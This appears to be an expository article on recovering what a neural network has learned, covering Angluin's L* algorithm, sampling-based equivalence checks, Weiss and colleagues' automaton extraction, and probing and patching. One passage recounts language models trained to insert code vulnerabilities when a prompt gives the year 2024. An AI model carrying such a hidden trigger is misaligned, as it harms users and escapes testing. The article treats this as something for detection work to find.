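# Recovering what a neural network has learned by querying it, and how this differs from inspecting its weights

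## Learned concepts, queries and internal computation

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs on example inputs are close to the desired ones, but nobody writes down the rule the trained network follows. Researchers can recover this rule in two ways. One is to treat the network as an oracle, using an algorithm that submits inputs, records the outputs and builds a readable description, such as a small state machine or a decision tree, that gives the same outputs. The other, called mechanistic interpretability, is to study the numbers the network computes between input and output.

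The theory behind querying dates from the 1980s and was not specific to neural networks. Mechanistic interpretability came to prominence after 2020, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces its history to much earlier work, including the state machines that researchers extracted from small networks in the 1990s. Both approaches raise the question of what we can infer about a network's internal computation from a description that matches every answer it gives.

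### Task, function and algorithm

In the parity problem, a network reads a string of 0s and 1s and should output yes if the string contains an even number of 1s and no otherwise. The correct output is yes for 0110, no for 0111, and yes for the empty string, since zero is even.

The task is the rule the trainers had in mind, which they convey to the network only through labelled examples. The function is what the network outputs on every possible string, including the infinitely many that nobody has tried. In learning theory, the concept is the set of inputs that get a yes. Interpretability researchers use the word differently; for Barez and colleagues, it means a reusable unit of information, such as the colour red. The internal algorithm is the sequence of intermediate quantities the network computes to reach its answer.

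A network can fit its training examples perfectly and still compute the wrong function. In *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025), van Rossem and Saxe trained recurrent networks on parity. A recurrent network reads a string one symbol at a time and after each symbol updates its hidden state, a list of numbers that is all it retains of what came before. The researchers varied the number of training strings and the scale of the initial weights, and every network learned its training set. Yet accuracy on strings of length 100 jumped at a sharp boundary from 50%, the level of guessing, to 100%. The networks that reached 100% had learned parity, while those at 50% had in effect memorised the training strings.

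A separate test set does not always reveal that a network has failed to learn the intended rule. In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018) used queries to extract automata from recurrent networks with 100% accuracy on both their training and test sets, and found strings that some of these networks got wrong.

Knowing which function a network computes does not settle which algorithm it uses. A network could compute parity by keeping a running bit that starts at "even" and flips at each 1, or by counting all the 1s and testing the total at the end. *Transformers*, the architecture behind most language models, take in the whole string at once and are well suited to counting. *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* (2022) presents a hand-built transformer whose first step finds the proportion of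 1s. *ALTA* (2024) describes a counting program that, much like ordinarily trained transformers, fails on strings with more 1s than the training examples had.

Barez and colleagues write that two models with identical input–output behaviour may compute in radically different ways, one using robust features and the other brittle shortcuts. "Identical" here can only mean identical on the inputs tested, since two networks that agree on every input also fail on the same inputs. Even when two networks agree on every input, their algorithms still matter to anyone who wants to change them, for instance to remove one capability without damaging others.

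### Queries and the descriptions they produce

Someone with black-box access to a network can only submit inputs and see outputs. White-box access adds the weights and the activations, which are the intermediate numbers the network computes as it turns an input into an output.

In *Queries and Concept Learning*, Angluin (1988) described the kinds of query a learning algorithm might make to an oracle. Two of them matter most for neural networks. A membership query asks whether a single input, such as 0110, is in the target set, and the oracle answers yes or no. An equivalence query asks whether a proposed description of the whole set is correct. If it isn't, the oracle returns a counterexample, an input on which the proposal and the target disagree. Suppose the target is the set of strings with an even number of 1s, and the proposal is "yes if the string ends in 0". The string 10 is a counterexample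 because it ends in 0 but has an odd number of 1s. The string 11 is another because it ends in 1 but has an even number of 1s. Angluin requires the algorithm to succeed whichever counterexample the oracle returns.

The descriptions that an algorithm is able to propose make up its hypothesis class, and its designer fixes this class in advance. For strings the usual choice is the deterministic finite automaton, or DFA. A DFA has finitely many states. It begins in a designated state, moves to another (or stays put) with each symbol it reads, and accepts or rejects according to the state in which it ends. Parity needs two:

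| State | Next state on reading 0 | Next state on reading 1 | Answer if the string ends here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even (start) | Even | Odd | yes |
| Odd | Odd | Even | no |

Given the input 1011, the machine passes through Odd, Odd, Even and Odd, and outputs no. *Finite Automata and Their Decision Problems* (Rabin and Scott, 1959) treats a machine with this yes-or-no output as a "black box" and sets aside how it was built.

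The hypothesis class can make a simple function look complicated. A decision tree that tests one position of the string at a time can also express parity, but it needs 1,024 leaves for strings of length 10, because a path that skips any position cannot determine the parity. Limiting an algorithm to trees with 15 such tests would make its output agree with a perfect parity network barely more often than a coin flip would.

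Researchers call that rate of agreement fidelity. It differs from accuracy, which is how often the network or the description gets the task right. A description with perfect fidelity repeats the network's mistakes, because it is meant to describe the network. Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, measured both fidelity and accuracy for decision trees extracted from networks. On heart-disease cases, the trees agreed with the networks 94.1% of the time and were right 81.8% of the time, while the networks were right 84.5% of the time.

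### Why the algorithm picks its own inputs

Many algorithms learn automata from a fixed set of labelled strings, an approach called passive learning. But a network can label any string with little computation, so an algorithm can choose which strings to test. For example, to check whether a parity network treats the prefixes 1 and 111 alike, an algorithm can append the same ending to both, such as 0010, compare the two answers, and then try another ending. A random collection of long strings rarely contains such a pair. Angluin's L* algorithm, the standard method for learning a DFA from queries, relies on these comparisons.

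Craven and Shavlik make a similar case for decision trees, where queries bring in information "precisely where it is needed". Their heart-disease set has 303 patients. After four yes-or-no splits, a branch holds fewer than 20 of them on average, which is little evidence for choosing the next split. Their algorithm generates artificial patients who fit the branch, runs the network on them, and considers at least 1,000 cases before each split.

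This makes querying a stronger tool than what Barez and colleagues call behavioural interpretability, which they define by a model's outputs on a finite test set. Some of their objections to behavioural evaluation, such as test questions that leak into the training data, barely apply to an algorithm that generates its own inputs. Another objection still applies, as shown by an experiment they recount in which researchers trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. A query algorithm discovers this difference only if it happens to vary the year.

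However an algorithm chooses its inputs, it can try only finitely many strings, so some DFA agrees with parity up to the length of the longest one and accepts everything beyond it. Membership queries alone can never rule out every such DFA. An equivalence query could, but nobody has an oracle that answers one for a trained network. Weiss and colleagues think answering such queries is likely to be intractable, and *Example-Free Learning of Regular Languages with Prefix Queries* (2025) notes that many practical systems can answer membership queries but almost none can answer equivalence queries.

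Angluin describes a substitute. The algorithm draws random inputs, compares the description with the target on each, and treats agreement on all of them as a yes. If the two disagree on more than a fraction ε of inputs, weighted by how often each input comes up, then the chance that q independent draws all miss the disagreement is at most (1 − ε)^q. For ε = 1%, 299 draws bring that chance below 5%. The resulting description is "probably approximately correct", and only for inputs that come from the same source as the draws. (Weiss and colleagues instead compare the proposal with a coarse map of the network's hidden states, which takes white-box access.)

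Random queries are poor at finding rare exceptions. Suppose a network computes parity on every 20-bit string except one. There are 1,048,576 such strings, so 299 uniform draws miss the exception more than 99.9% of the time. Choosing queries more cleverly does not necessarily help. Angluin proves that an algorithm may need 2^n − 1 queries to identify a single unknown binary string of length n, even if it can use both membership queries and equivalence queries that each propose a single string.

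A finite set of queries could prove what a network computes if we already had a limit on its number of states. If two DFAs with m and n states differ on any string, they differ on one of at most m + n − 2 symbols. Parity needs only a two-state DFA, so if a network were known to behave like a DFA with at most five states, matching parity on all 63 binary strings of length five or less would prove that it computes parity. Nobody knows such a limit for a trained recurrent network. Its hidden state is a list of real numbers, and Weiss and colleagues note that the network may be equivalent to a machine with infinitely many states.

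### What inspection involves

White-box access reveals the weights, which fully determine the function a network computes, but Van Rossem and Saxe call them "a complete but poor representation" of the network. One of their parity networks had a layer of 100 hidden units, with 10,000 weights on the connections among those units alone. There are about 10^158 ways to number 100 units, and renumbering them rearranges the weights without changing any of the network's outputs. The list of weights also doesn't identify any of them as belonging to a running bit.

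Researchers run the network on chosen inputs and study the activations. They train a probe, a small model that is often a linear classifier, to predict some quantity from the activations, such as whether the number of 1s so far is even. If the probe succeeds on new strings, the activations contain that information, but Barez and colleagues stress that this does not show that the network uses it. The probe may also compute the answer itself. Suppose that a network's activations hold only the count of 1s. A flexible probe can learn to convert the count into parity, and the researcher will then wrongly conclude that the network kept track of parity. A linear probe that reads the count as a single number cannot make this conversion, because parity alternates as the count rises and no threshold separates even counts from odd ones. The survey advises researchers to prefer simple probes and to compare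 them with probes trained on random labels.

Researchers can use activation patching to test whether the network uses a piece of information. They replace some activations in one run with values from another and measure how much the output changes. For example, the string 1101 has three 1s, and 1001 has two. After two symbols, the network has read 11 in one run and 10 in the other. Suppose a probe has identified one number as the running bit. The researcher copies that number from the run on 1001 into the run on 1101 and lets the network read the remaining 01. If the answer changes from no to yes, the output depends on that number. If the answer doesn't change, the result is less conclusive, because a second copy of the bit elsewhere in the network may have preserved the answer.

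Researchers make a similar but larger claim when they identify a circuit, a set of components and connections that they hold responsible for a behaviour. They test the claim by disabling the circuit to see whether the behaviour degrades, and by disrupting everything outside it to see whether the behaviour survives. The survey estimates that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variance in the behaviour, leaving 20–40% to other parts of the network.

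These methods have their own assumptions. *Position* (2026), a paper on causal claims in interpretability, lists several. Patching assumes that the chosen components account for every causal route to the output, and that the patch does not activate normally dormant routes. Probing assumes that the information sits in a few units or a small subspace. The paper objects that researchers leave such assumptions unstated. One of its examples is a well-known study of the early language model GPT-2 Small that did not state whether the circuit it found was the whole mechanism.

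### From matching answers to the inside

Van Rossem and Saxe's work allows a direct comparison between a network's function and its internal states. They trained a network on all strings of up to 10 symbols, and its error fell to zero even on much longer strings, in tests of lengths up to 10,000. A query algorithm given enough of the network's answers, and nothing else, would return the two-state machine. The researchers instead built an automaton from the hidden states, treating each distinct hidden state as a state of the automaton and recording which state each symbol led to. This automaton had far more than two states because many were duplicates, meaning different hidden states from which every continuation gets the same answer. Merging the duplicates left two states.

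The answers therefore could not have revealed the duplicates, but they do constrain what happens inside the network. If a recurrent network computes parity on every string, its hidden state after a beginning with an even number of 1s must differ from its hidden state after one with an odd number. If the two states were the same, any continuation would get the same answer in both cases, and one of those answers would be wrong. The two-state machine is a lower bound on the distinctions that the hidden state has to preserve. It doesn't show whether the distinction is stored in one unit or spread over a hundred, or whether the network flips a bit or does something more roundabout. The bound also depends on the architecture, since a transformer can keep activations for every position in the string and doesn't have to store the whole history in a single hidden state.

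## Building an automaton from answers

Angluin's L* algorithm (1987) builds a deterministic finite automaton from an oracle's answers to membership and equivalence queries. Learning theorists call an oracle that can answer both a minimally adequate teacher. Vaandrager, Garhewal and colleagues wrote in *A New Approach for Active Automata Learning Based on Apartness* (2021) that algorithms of this type "completely dominate" the field. Engineers use them to find bugs in implementations of security protocols and to check that rewritten software behaves like the original. A trained network can take the place of the software because L* needs only answers from its oracle.

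### The observation table

L* records the network's answers in an observation table. Each row is labeled with a prefix (the beginning of a string) and each column with a suffix (the end). Each cell holds the network's answer for the row's prefix followed by the column's suffix. Filling a cell takes one membership query, unless another cell already holds the answer for the same string.

Some of the prefixes serve as the states of the machine being built. The table also has a row for each of these prefixes extended by each symbol of the alphabet. The table is closed if the row of every extended prefix matches the row of some state. If the row of an extended prefix matches no state's row, the algorithm makes that prefix a new state and adds rows for its extensions.

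A closed table determines a DFA. The empty prefix is the starting state. When the machine is in the state for prefix p and reads a symbol, it moves to the state whose row matches the row of p extended by that symbol. A state accepts if the network accepts its prefix. L* submits this DFA as an equivalence query and stops if the answer is yes. Otherwise it receives a counterexample, uses it to add a column, and repeats the process.

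### Counting 1s in threes

Suppose a network accepts a string of 0s and 1s exactly when the number of 1s is divisible by 3. It accepts the empty string, 000 and 10101, and rejects 1 and 11. The algorithm is given the alphabet but not the rule. The steps below follow *Exactly Learning Regular Languages with Membership and Equivalence Queries* (Worrell, 2017), which presents L* with refinements by Rivest and Schapire.

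The table starts with the empty prefix as its only state and the empty suffix as its only column. The network accepts the empty string and 0 but rejects 1. The row for 1 matches no existing state, so 1 becomes a second state, and the algorithm queries 10 and 11. The network rejects both, so their rows match the row for 1, and the table is closed after five membership queries.

| Prefix | Nothing added | Role in the machine |
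|---|---|---|
| (empty) | yes | State A, the start |
| 1 | no | State B, reached from A on reading 1 |
| 0 | yes | A stays in A on reading 0 |
| 10 | no | B stays in B on reading 0 |
| 11 | no | B stays in B on reading 1 |

The first proposal therefore has two states and accepts only strings without 1s. It agrees with all five answers, but the equivalence query returns the counterexample 111, which the network accepts and the proposed machine rejects.

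To find where the proposed machine goes wrong, the algorithm runs it on 111 one symbol at a time. After each symbol, the algorithm replaces the part already read with the prefix for the machine's current state and checks the network's answer to the resulting string.

| Symbols read | State's prefix | Symbols left | Resulting string | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (empty) | 111 | 111 | yes |
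| 1 | 1 | 11 | 111 | yes |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 11 | no |
| 3 | 1 | (none) | 1 | no |

The first answer in such a list is always the network's answer to the counterexample, and the last is the machine's. These differ, so the answer must change somewhere in the list. Here it changes at the second symbol, where the machine puts 11 in the same state as 1. Adding a 1 to each separates them, because the network accepts 111 and rejects 11. The algorithm therefore makes 11 a state and adds the suffix 1 as a column. A binary search finds a change in about log₂ m queries for a counterexample of length m, or about ten queries for 1,000 symbols.

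| Prefix | Nothing added | 1 added | Role in the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | yes | no | State A, the start |
| 1 | no | no | State B, reached from A on reading 1 |
| 11 | no | yes | State C, reached from B on reading 1 |
| 0 | yes | no | A stays in A on reading 0 |
| 10 | no | no | B stays in B on reading 0 |
| 110 | no | yes | C stays in C on reading 0 |
| 111 | yes | no | C returns to A on reading 1 |

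Every row below the three states matches one of them, so the table is closed again. The second proposed automaton cycles from A to B to C and back to A as it reads 1s, stays put on 0s, and accepts only in A. The second equivalence query returns yes. The table has 14 cells, but the strings 1, 11 and 111 each fill two of them, so there are 11 distinct membership queries.

Angluin's original version instead adds the counterexample, 111, and all its prefixes as rows, then checks the table for consistency. *Learning Automata* (Smofsky and Panangaden, 2024) gives pseudocode for this check. A table is inconsistent if two of these prefixes have matching rows, but adding the same symbol to both gives prefixes whose rows differ. Here 1 and 11 have matching rows, while 11 and 111 do not, so the algorithm adds the suffix 1. It finds the same three states after 14 membership queries instead of 11.

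One counterexample is not always enough to correct a proposed automaton. In Worrell's example, the target is the set of strings over a and b in which the number of b's leaves remainder 3 when divided by 4. The first proposal has one state and rejects everything, so the string bbb is a counterexample. The second has two states but still rejects everything, so bbb is a counterexample again. The third has the necessary four states and is correct.

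### What a state stands for

The table compares prefixes on a few suffixes. The Myhill–Nerode theorem covers the case where they are compared on all suffixes. Two strings u and v are equivalent if uw and vw get the same answer for every ending w. By the theorem, a set of strings is regular, meaning that some DFA accepts exactly that set, if and only if it has finitely many equivalence classes (Fica and Otop, 2025, *Active Automata Learning with Advice*). These classes correspond to the states of the minimal DFA, the one with the fewest states.

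If a DFA reaches the same state after u and after v, it gives the same answers from then on, so any correct DFA needs at least one state for each class. One state per class is also enough, because if u and v are equivalent, then so are u0 and v0, and so are u1 and v1. The current class and the next symbol therefore determine the next class. In a correct DFA with exactly one state per class, the classes determine every transition and answer, so the minimal DFA is unique apart from the names of its states.

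The example has three classes, one for each remainder when the number of 1s is divided by 3. The strings 1, 0100 and 1111 all belong to state B, although they differ in length and in their number of 1s, because any ending that brings the number of 1s to a multiple of 3 for one of them does so for the others.

A state of the extracted machine is thus a class of inputs with the same future answers. It is defined by the network's behaviour, without reference to neurons, layers or weights. State C consists of the strings whose number of 1s leaves remainder 2, however the network represents that remainder. A recurrent network and a transformer that compute the same function have the same minimal DFA, so the DFA can't be used to tell which of the two it came from.

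The table gives better evidence that two prefixes belong to different states than that they belong to the same one. States B and C differ because the network rejects 11 and accepts 111, and later answers can't change that as long as the network always gives the same answer to the same string. But 111 and the empty prefix share a state only because no suffix in the table separates them. The first proposal wrongly merged 1 and 11 on the same kind of evidence.

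Vaandrager and colleagues built their algorithm, L#, around this asymmetry. It stores the queries in a tree instead of a table and records which points in the tree are "apart", meaning that some ending has already produced different outputs from them. Further answers can add apart pairs but never remove them. Worrell proves by the same principle that L* never has more states than the minimal DFA. For DFAs extracted from recurrent networks, Weiss and colleagues point out that a concrete input to the network justifies each separate state.

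If no DFA computes the network's function, this growth never stops. Suppose a network accepts exactly the balanced strings of opening and closing brackets. Five closing brackets complete the string after five opening brackets but not after six, so a DFA would need a separate state for every number of unclosed brackets. Each DFA that L* proposes therefore has a counterexample, and each counterexample adds at least one state. L* can keep producing larger DFAs that handle deeper nesting, so whoever runs it has to decide when to stop.

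Researchers have also used the theorem without extracting a machine at all, to test whether navigation models treat equivalent routes alike.

### How many queries L* needs

Let n be the number of states in the minimal DFA, k the number of symbols in the alphabet, and m the length of the longest counterexample. Every failed equivalence query adds at least one state, so L* makes at most n equivalence queries. For the original algorithm, *Learning Automata with Name Allocation* (2025) gives a bound of order kn²m on the number of membership queries. With the binary search, Worrell's bound is n²(k + 1) + n log₂ m. In the example above, n = 3, k = 2 and m = 3, so Worrell's bound allows at most 31 membership queries. The algorithm used 11.

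The difference between the two bounds matters for long counterexamples. For a DFA with 100 states over a 26-letter alphabet and counterexamples of up to 1,000 symbols, kn²m is 260 million, while Worrell's bound is about 271,000. L# has a bound of the same order as Worrell's, and Vaandrager and colleagues report that the best descendants of L* do no better. They also count the total number of symbols in all the queries, which is of the order of kmn² + nm log m. For a network that reads one symbol at a time, this total is a better measure of the computation required than the number of queries.

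*Query Learning of Advice and Nominal Automata* (2024) describes a bound by Chase and Freitag that is independent of counterexample length but depends more heavily on the number of states. Worst-case bounds can be a poor guide to practice. *Learning to Prove Safety over Parameterised Concurrent Systems (Full Version)* (2017) compares the Rivest and Schapire version with one by Kearns and Vazirani, whose bound on membership queries is n²(nk + m). On verification problems, the Kearns and Vazirani version usually needed a few more equivalence queries but far fewer membership queries.

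Fica and Otop reduce the number of queries by giving the algorithm advice about the target, in the form of rules for rewriting one string into another without changing its answer. In the example, one such rule could be that deleting a 0 makes no difference. The 11 queries then fall to five, on strings of zero to four 1s, and the algorithm infers the remaining answers. But Fica and Otop warn that wrong advice can prevent the algorithm from learning the target. This is a serious risk with a trained network, because the rule about 0s is true of the task but the network may have learned something else. An algorithm that used the rule would never query strings containing 0s, so it could not detect that the network gets some of them wrong.

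### Random samples in place of equivalence queries

All of these bounds assume an oracle that answers equivalence queries. Membership queries, which ask the network about single strings, cannot replace that oracle. *Canonical Algebraic Generators in Automata Learning* (2023) traces this limit to Moore's work on the problem in the 1950s.

Reading a network's weights does not, in general, let us determine whether an automaton matches it. Marzouk and de la Higuera (2020), in *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks*, studied recurrent networks that assign a number to each string and use the ReLU function, which replaces negative values with zero. They proved that no algorithm can decide, for every such network and every weighted automaton (a finite-state machine that also assigns numbers to strings), whether the two agree on all strings. When the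 length of the strings is limited, the problem is EXP-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem that a computer can solve in exponential time.

The proof relies on an older construction by Siegelmann and colleagues, in which a single hidden unit stores a string of bits as a fraction. The first bit is worth 1/4, the second 1/16, the third 1/64 and so on, so 101 becomes 1/4 + 1/64. Simple arithmetic on the fraction can add or remove a bit at the front, so the unit works as a stack. Two stacks are enough to simulate any computer program. A general method for checking equivalence would therefore answer questions about arbitrary programs that no algorithm can answer.

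The construction needs numbers of unlimited precision. A network on a real computer stores each number in a fixed number of bits, so it has finitely many states and an exact check is possible in principle. In practice, the limit on the number of states is too large to be useful. A recurrent network with 100 hidden units of 32 bits each could have up to 2^3200 states, or about 10^963.

For random sampling, the substitute that Angluin described, the previous section gave the calculation for a single proposal. But L* may make many proposals, and each one is another chance for a bad machine to pass. To allow for this, the sample grows. Let ε be the error that the user will tolerate and δ the probability of failure. At the i-th equivalence query, the algorithm draws

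(1/ε)(ln(1/δ) + i ln 2)

inputs, rounded up. Any input on which the machine and the network disagree serves as the counterexample. For ε = δ = 0.01, the first equivalence query takes 530 draws, the second 600 and the tenth 1,154.

The sample sizes keep the total risk below δ. If a proposed automaton has an error rate of ε or more, the chance that q draws all miss its errors is at most (1 − ε)^q, which is no greater than e^(−εq). With q from the formula, this upper bound is δ/2^i for the i-th proposal. For δ = 0.01, the risk is at most 0.5% at the first proposal, 0.25% at the second and 0.125% at the third, and the sum never exceeds 1% however many proposals there are.

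In the example with multiples of three, the samples could be uniformly random 20-bit strings. The first proposal is wrong on about a third of them, so the algorithm finds a counterexample after three draws on average. That string is much longer than 111, but the binary search still leads to the prefix 11 and to a suffix that separates it from 1. The second proposal is correct and passes all 600 draws, so checking the machine takes many more queries than building it.

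With probability at least 1 − δ, L* returns a machine that disagrees with the network on less than a fraction ε of inputs. This fraction is measured under the same probability distribution that the sampled inputs are drawn from, so inputs that the distribution never produces don't count toward it. Angluin's proof works for any fixed distribution, as long as the draws are independent, but it doesn't guarantee agreement on any particular input.

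This guarantee still allows many errors when the network accepts strings of any length. Suppose the sampler builds each string symbol by symbol and stops with probability 1/10 before each new symbol. Fewer than 1% of its strings have 44 or more symbols, so a machine could be wrong about all of those strings and still satisfy the guarantee for ε = 0.01. Using another sampler would only change the cut-off, because under any distribution the strings beyond some length have a total probability below 1%.

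According to *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020), Mayr and Yovine adapted the sampling version of L* to neural networks. Da Silva and Yovine (2026), in *Learning of Tree Automata Applied to Neural Language Acceptors*, use the same sample sizes to extract grammars from transformers that give only yes-or-no answers. Their algorithm represents strings as trees and samples the trees uniformly, so their guarantee covers random trees, not the text someone might give the network. They also record how often the network accepts badly formed strings among the learner's membership queries, but warn that this rate carries no such guarantee, because the course of learning determines which strings the learner queries.

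Sampling also finds counterexamples slowly once the automaton closely resembles the network, which is one reason Weiss and colleagues use the network's hidden states to help search for them instead.

### A machine that accepts one secret string

Suppose a network accepts a single secret string of 20 bits and rejects everything else. The minimal DFA has only 22 states. Twenty-one record how many symbols have matched the secret so far, from 0 to 20, and one is for strings that can no longer match.

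Finding the string by membership queries alone can take 1,048,575 attempts, which is Angluin's bound of 2^n − 1 for n = 20. In the proof, an opponent answers no to every query without having chosen a secret string. Each answer rules out at most one of the 1,048,576 candidates, so the opponent can keep answering no until only one is left. Knowing in advance that the DFA has 22 states does not help, because every candidate has a DFA of that size.

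With its first exact equivalence query, however, L* finds the secret. It queries the empty string, 0 and 1, which the network rejects, and then proposes a one-state machine that rejects everything. This machine and the network disagree only on the secret, so the counterexample must be the secret. By Worrell's worst-case bound, L* needs at most 22 equivalence queries and fewer than 1,600 membership queries in total to learn the whole automaton, provided that no counterexample is longer than about 40 symbols.

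Angluin (1990) proved in *Negative Results for Equivalence Queries* that equivalence queries alone are not enough either, since no algorithm can use them to learn every DFA in polynomial time. For certain families of DFAs, an opponent can answer every proposal of moderate size with a counterexample that rules out only a tiny fraction of the remaining candidates. L* is efficient because it uses counterexamples from equivalence queries to discover that a distinction is missing, and membership queries to work out what it is.

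L* usually fails to find the secret when sampling replaces the exact equivalence query. If the samples are uniform 20-bit strings, 530 draws include the secret in about one run in 2,000. In the other runs, the algorithm makes 533 membership queries and then accepts a machine that rejects every string. This machine misses the secret, the only 20-bit string that the network accepts. It still satisfies the guarantee, because its error rate on such strings is less than one in a million, far below the permitted 1%.

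A smaller ε does not solve the problem. To guarantee exact agreement on 20-bit strings, ε would have to be 1/1,048,576, and the first equivalence query would then take about 5.6 million draws, more than five times as many as it takes to try every string once. Drawing samples from a different source could help much more. If the network checked passwords and one in twenty of its logged inputs was the correct password, 530 draws from those logs would miss that password less than twice in a trillion runs.

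## Recurrent networks that recognise brackets and email addresses

In 2018, Weiss and colleagues ran L* with a trained recurrent network as the oracle, which as far as they knew nobody had done before. Their networks were GRUs and LSTMs, two designs then in wide use, and each network read a string of symbols and output yes or no. They answered equivalence queries with a new method that uses the network's hidden states to look for counterexamples.

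### Walking through two machines at once

Since a recurrent network may have infinitely many hidden states, Weiss and colleagues sort them into a finite number of groups and treat each group as a single state. This gives a DFA that approximates the network. To find which group follows another on a given symbol, the method takes the first hidden state it reached in the starting group, feeds the network that symbol, and checks which group the new hidden state falls in.

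The rough DFA and the DFA that L* proposes are both guesses about the same network, so if they differ, at least one is wrong. The method walks through both in parallel, starting from the empty string, and records which states of the proposed DFA it pairs with each group. L* proposes only minimal DFAs, in which any two states give different answers on some suffix, so a group paired with two states indicates a mistake. Two groups paired with the same state don't, because they may be duplicates.

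Suppose two strings lead to the same group but to different states of the proposed DFA. The method finds a suffix that separates the two states, adds it to both strings, and runs the network on the extended strings. If the network's output differs from the DFA's on either extended string, that string is a counterexample for L*. If the outputs match on both, the network accepts one and rejects the other, so the group contains hidden states that do not belong together. The method then splits the group and starts the walk again.

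The network that accepts a string when its number of 1s is divisible by 3 can serve as an example. The first DFA that L* proposed for it accepts in state A, moves to state B at the first 1, and stays there, rejecting. At the start, all hidden states are in one group. The empty string pairs this group with A, and the string 1 pairs it with B. The network accepts the empty string and rejects 1, just as the DFA does, so the fault lies with the group. Suppose that splitting it produces three groups, one for each remainder. The second walk then goes like this:

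| String read | Group of the hidden state | State of the proposed DFA |
|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 1 | A |
| 0 | 1 | A |
| 1 | 2 | B |
| 10 | 2 | B |
| 11 | 3 | B |
| 110 | 3 | B |
| 111 | 1 | B |

The last row pairs group 1 with B, but the first row paired it with A. This time the network accepts 111 and the DFA rejects it, so 111 goes to L* as a counterexample.

If the split had produced only two groups, with 1 and 11 in the same one, both machines would have been wrong in the same way. The walk would have ended without a conflict, and the method would have accepted the wrong DFA. Agreement between the machines does not prove that either one matches the network, and Weiss and colleagues do not claim that it does.

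The first split is deliberately crude, to make early mistakes of this kind less likely. It divides the space in two along each of the ten numbers in the hidden state that differ most between the conflicting cases, which gives up to 1,024 groups. Every later split adds one group, using a support vector machine, a classifier that draws a boundary around the hidden state that caused the conflict. The researchers also supply one string that the network accepts and one that it rejects, as possible counterexamples. In an extended version of the study, published in 2024, Weiss and colleagues left out such precautions. In most settings the method then stopped at DFAs with about two states, which agreed with their networks on only 54% to 75% of strings.

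The method needs white-box access because it reads hidden states and continues the computation from them, but it uses them only to guide the search. L* builds its DFA from the network's outputs, and the method checks every counterexample against the network before passing it to L*. A bad grouping of hidden states can waste time or end the search too soon, but it cannot put a false distinction into the DFA. Although the method is a hybrid, its DFA describes the network's function in the same way as one from a purely black-box method. Wickramasinghe, Howe and Daviaud later proposed a variant that divides the hidden states with hyperplanes.

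### Languages with a known answer

Weiss and colleagues first tested the method on the Tomita grammars, a long-standing benchmark of seven small languages over 0 and 1. One contains every string without three 0s in a row, and another contains every string with an even number of 0s and an even number of 1s. Each language can be recognised by an automaton with at most five states. The researchers trained one GRU on each language, and the method recovered the correct automaton from each network in under 2 seconds.

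This benchmark was too easy to show whether hidden states help. In the extended version, the researchers also tried answering equivalence queries with only random strings, up to 1,000 per query, and this also recovered all seven grammars, in about 10 seconds each.

A harder test used 54 networks, each trained on a randomly generated DFA with 5 or 10 states and an alphabet of 3 or 5 letters. With a limit of 30 seconds per network, the method finished with a DFA for exactly the target language in 36 cases. In one of the other 18, it accepted a two-state DFA that matched the network poorly. In many of the rest, it ran out of time with a DFA that was larger than the target but agreed with the network on more than 99% of strings. One of these DFAs had 155 states, while its target had 10. The extra states might reflect rare mistakes by the network.

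### Brackets to depth eight

The difference between the two ways of finding counterexamples is much clearer with brackets. The researchers trained a GRU and an LSTM to recognise whether the brackets balance in strings made of the letters a to z and round brackets. Each network was trained on about 44,600 strings, with brackets nested up to 11 deep, and classified all of them correctly. Since no DFA can handle every nesting depth, the researchers compared the depths that the extracted DFAs could handle.

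Weiss and colleagues gave each method 400 seconds:

| Network | Source of counterexamples | Greatest depth reached | Agreement with the network on its training strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | Hidden states | 8 | 99.98% |
| GRU | Random strings | 2 | 87.12% |
| LSTM | Hidden states | 8 | 99.98% |
| LSTM | Random strings | 3 | 94.19% |

The search through hidden states produced short counterexamples such as (()), ((())) and (((()))), each of which raised the nesting depth by one. None took longer than 14 seconds to find. The random sampler drew up to 1,000 strings of each length and rarely produced balanced brackets. The chance that six random symbols from this alphabet form ((())) is about 1 in 482 million. Longer strings offer more ways to nest brackets with letters in between, but the sampler still needed 231.5 seconds to find its one example of depth three, a 24-symbol string full of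 irrelevant letters.

Near the end of the GRU run, the search found a string with unbalanced brackets that the network accepted. The next DFA resembled the earlier ones but, unlike them, did not describe balanced brackets up to any particular depth. The GRU had fitted peculiarities of its deeply nested training strings, and extraction with the random sampler never got far enough to reveal this.

### Perfect scores on the wrong concept

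The best-known case in the study is an LSTM trained to accept simple email addresses: letters and digits, an @, more letters and digits, and then .com, .net or .co. followed by a two-letter country code. The network classified all 40,000 training strings and all 2,000 test strings correctly. Within seconds, the search through its hidden states returned 25.net, which the network accepted although the string has no @. It also accepted 2hs.net and 5x.nem. Random sampling found no counterexample in 400 seconds beyond the one the researchers had supplied.

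Two other LSTM and GRU networks with perfect training and test scores had similar results. One was supposed to accept strings in which the digits 1 to 5 all appear in order, possibly repeated and with letters among them. The other was supposed to accept simple lists in the data format JSON, with items separated by commas and enclosed in square brackets. The table gives the smallest DFA for each intended language, including the state for strings that no continuation can make acceptable, and the last DFA that L* proposed within 400 seconds.

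| Intended language | States needed | States in the last DFA | A string the network wrongly accepted | Agreement with the network on its training strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email addresses | 13 | 134 | 25.net | Near chance |
| Digits in order | 7 | 118 | aca11 | 100% |
| JSON lists | 6 | 441 | [S, | 100% |

For the digits, L* proposed the intended seven-state automaton after 9.5 seconds. After another 85 seconds of searching, it found that the network accepts the string aca11, even though the digits 2 to 5 are missing. Anyone who had stopped at the first automaton would have concluded that the network had learned its task.

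These networks had learned a different concept from the intended one, and their test scores did not rule this out. If a network gets all of 2,000 test strings right, its error rate on strings from the same source is probably below 0.15%. But the same generators produced the training and test strings, by making valid examples and then mutating some of them. The test therefore could not reveal mistakes on strings the generators rarely produce. Weiss and colleagues advise "extreme caution" about judging what a network has learned from its test score. They found such failures "annoyingly frequent".

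The counterexamples are the most reliable result here. Anyone can confirm that the network misclassifies 25.net by running it once, and that error refutes the claim that the network recognises email addresses, even if the extracted DFA is inaccurate.

### When no small automaton fits

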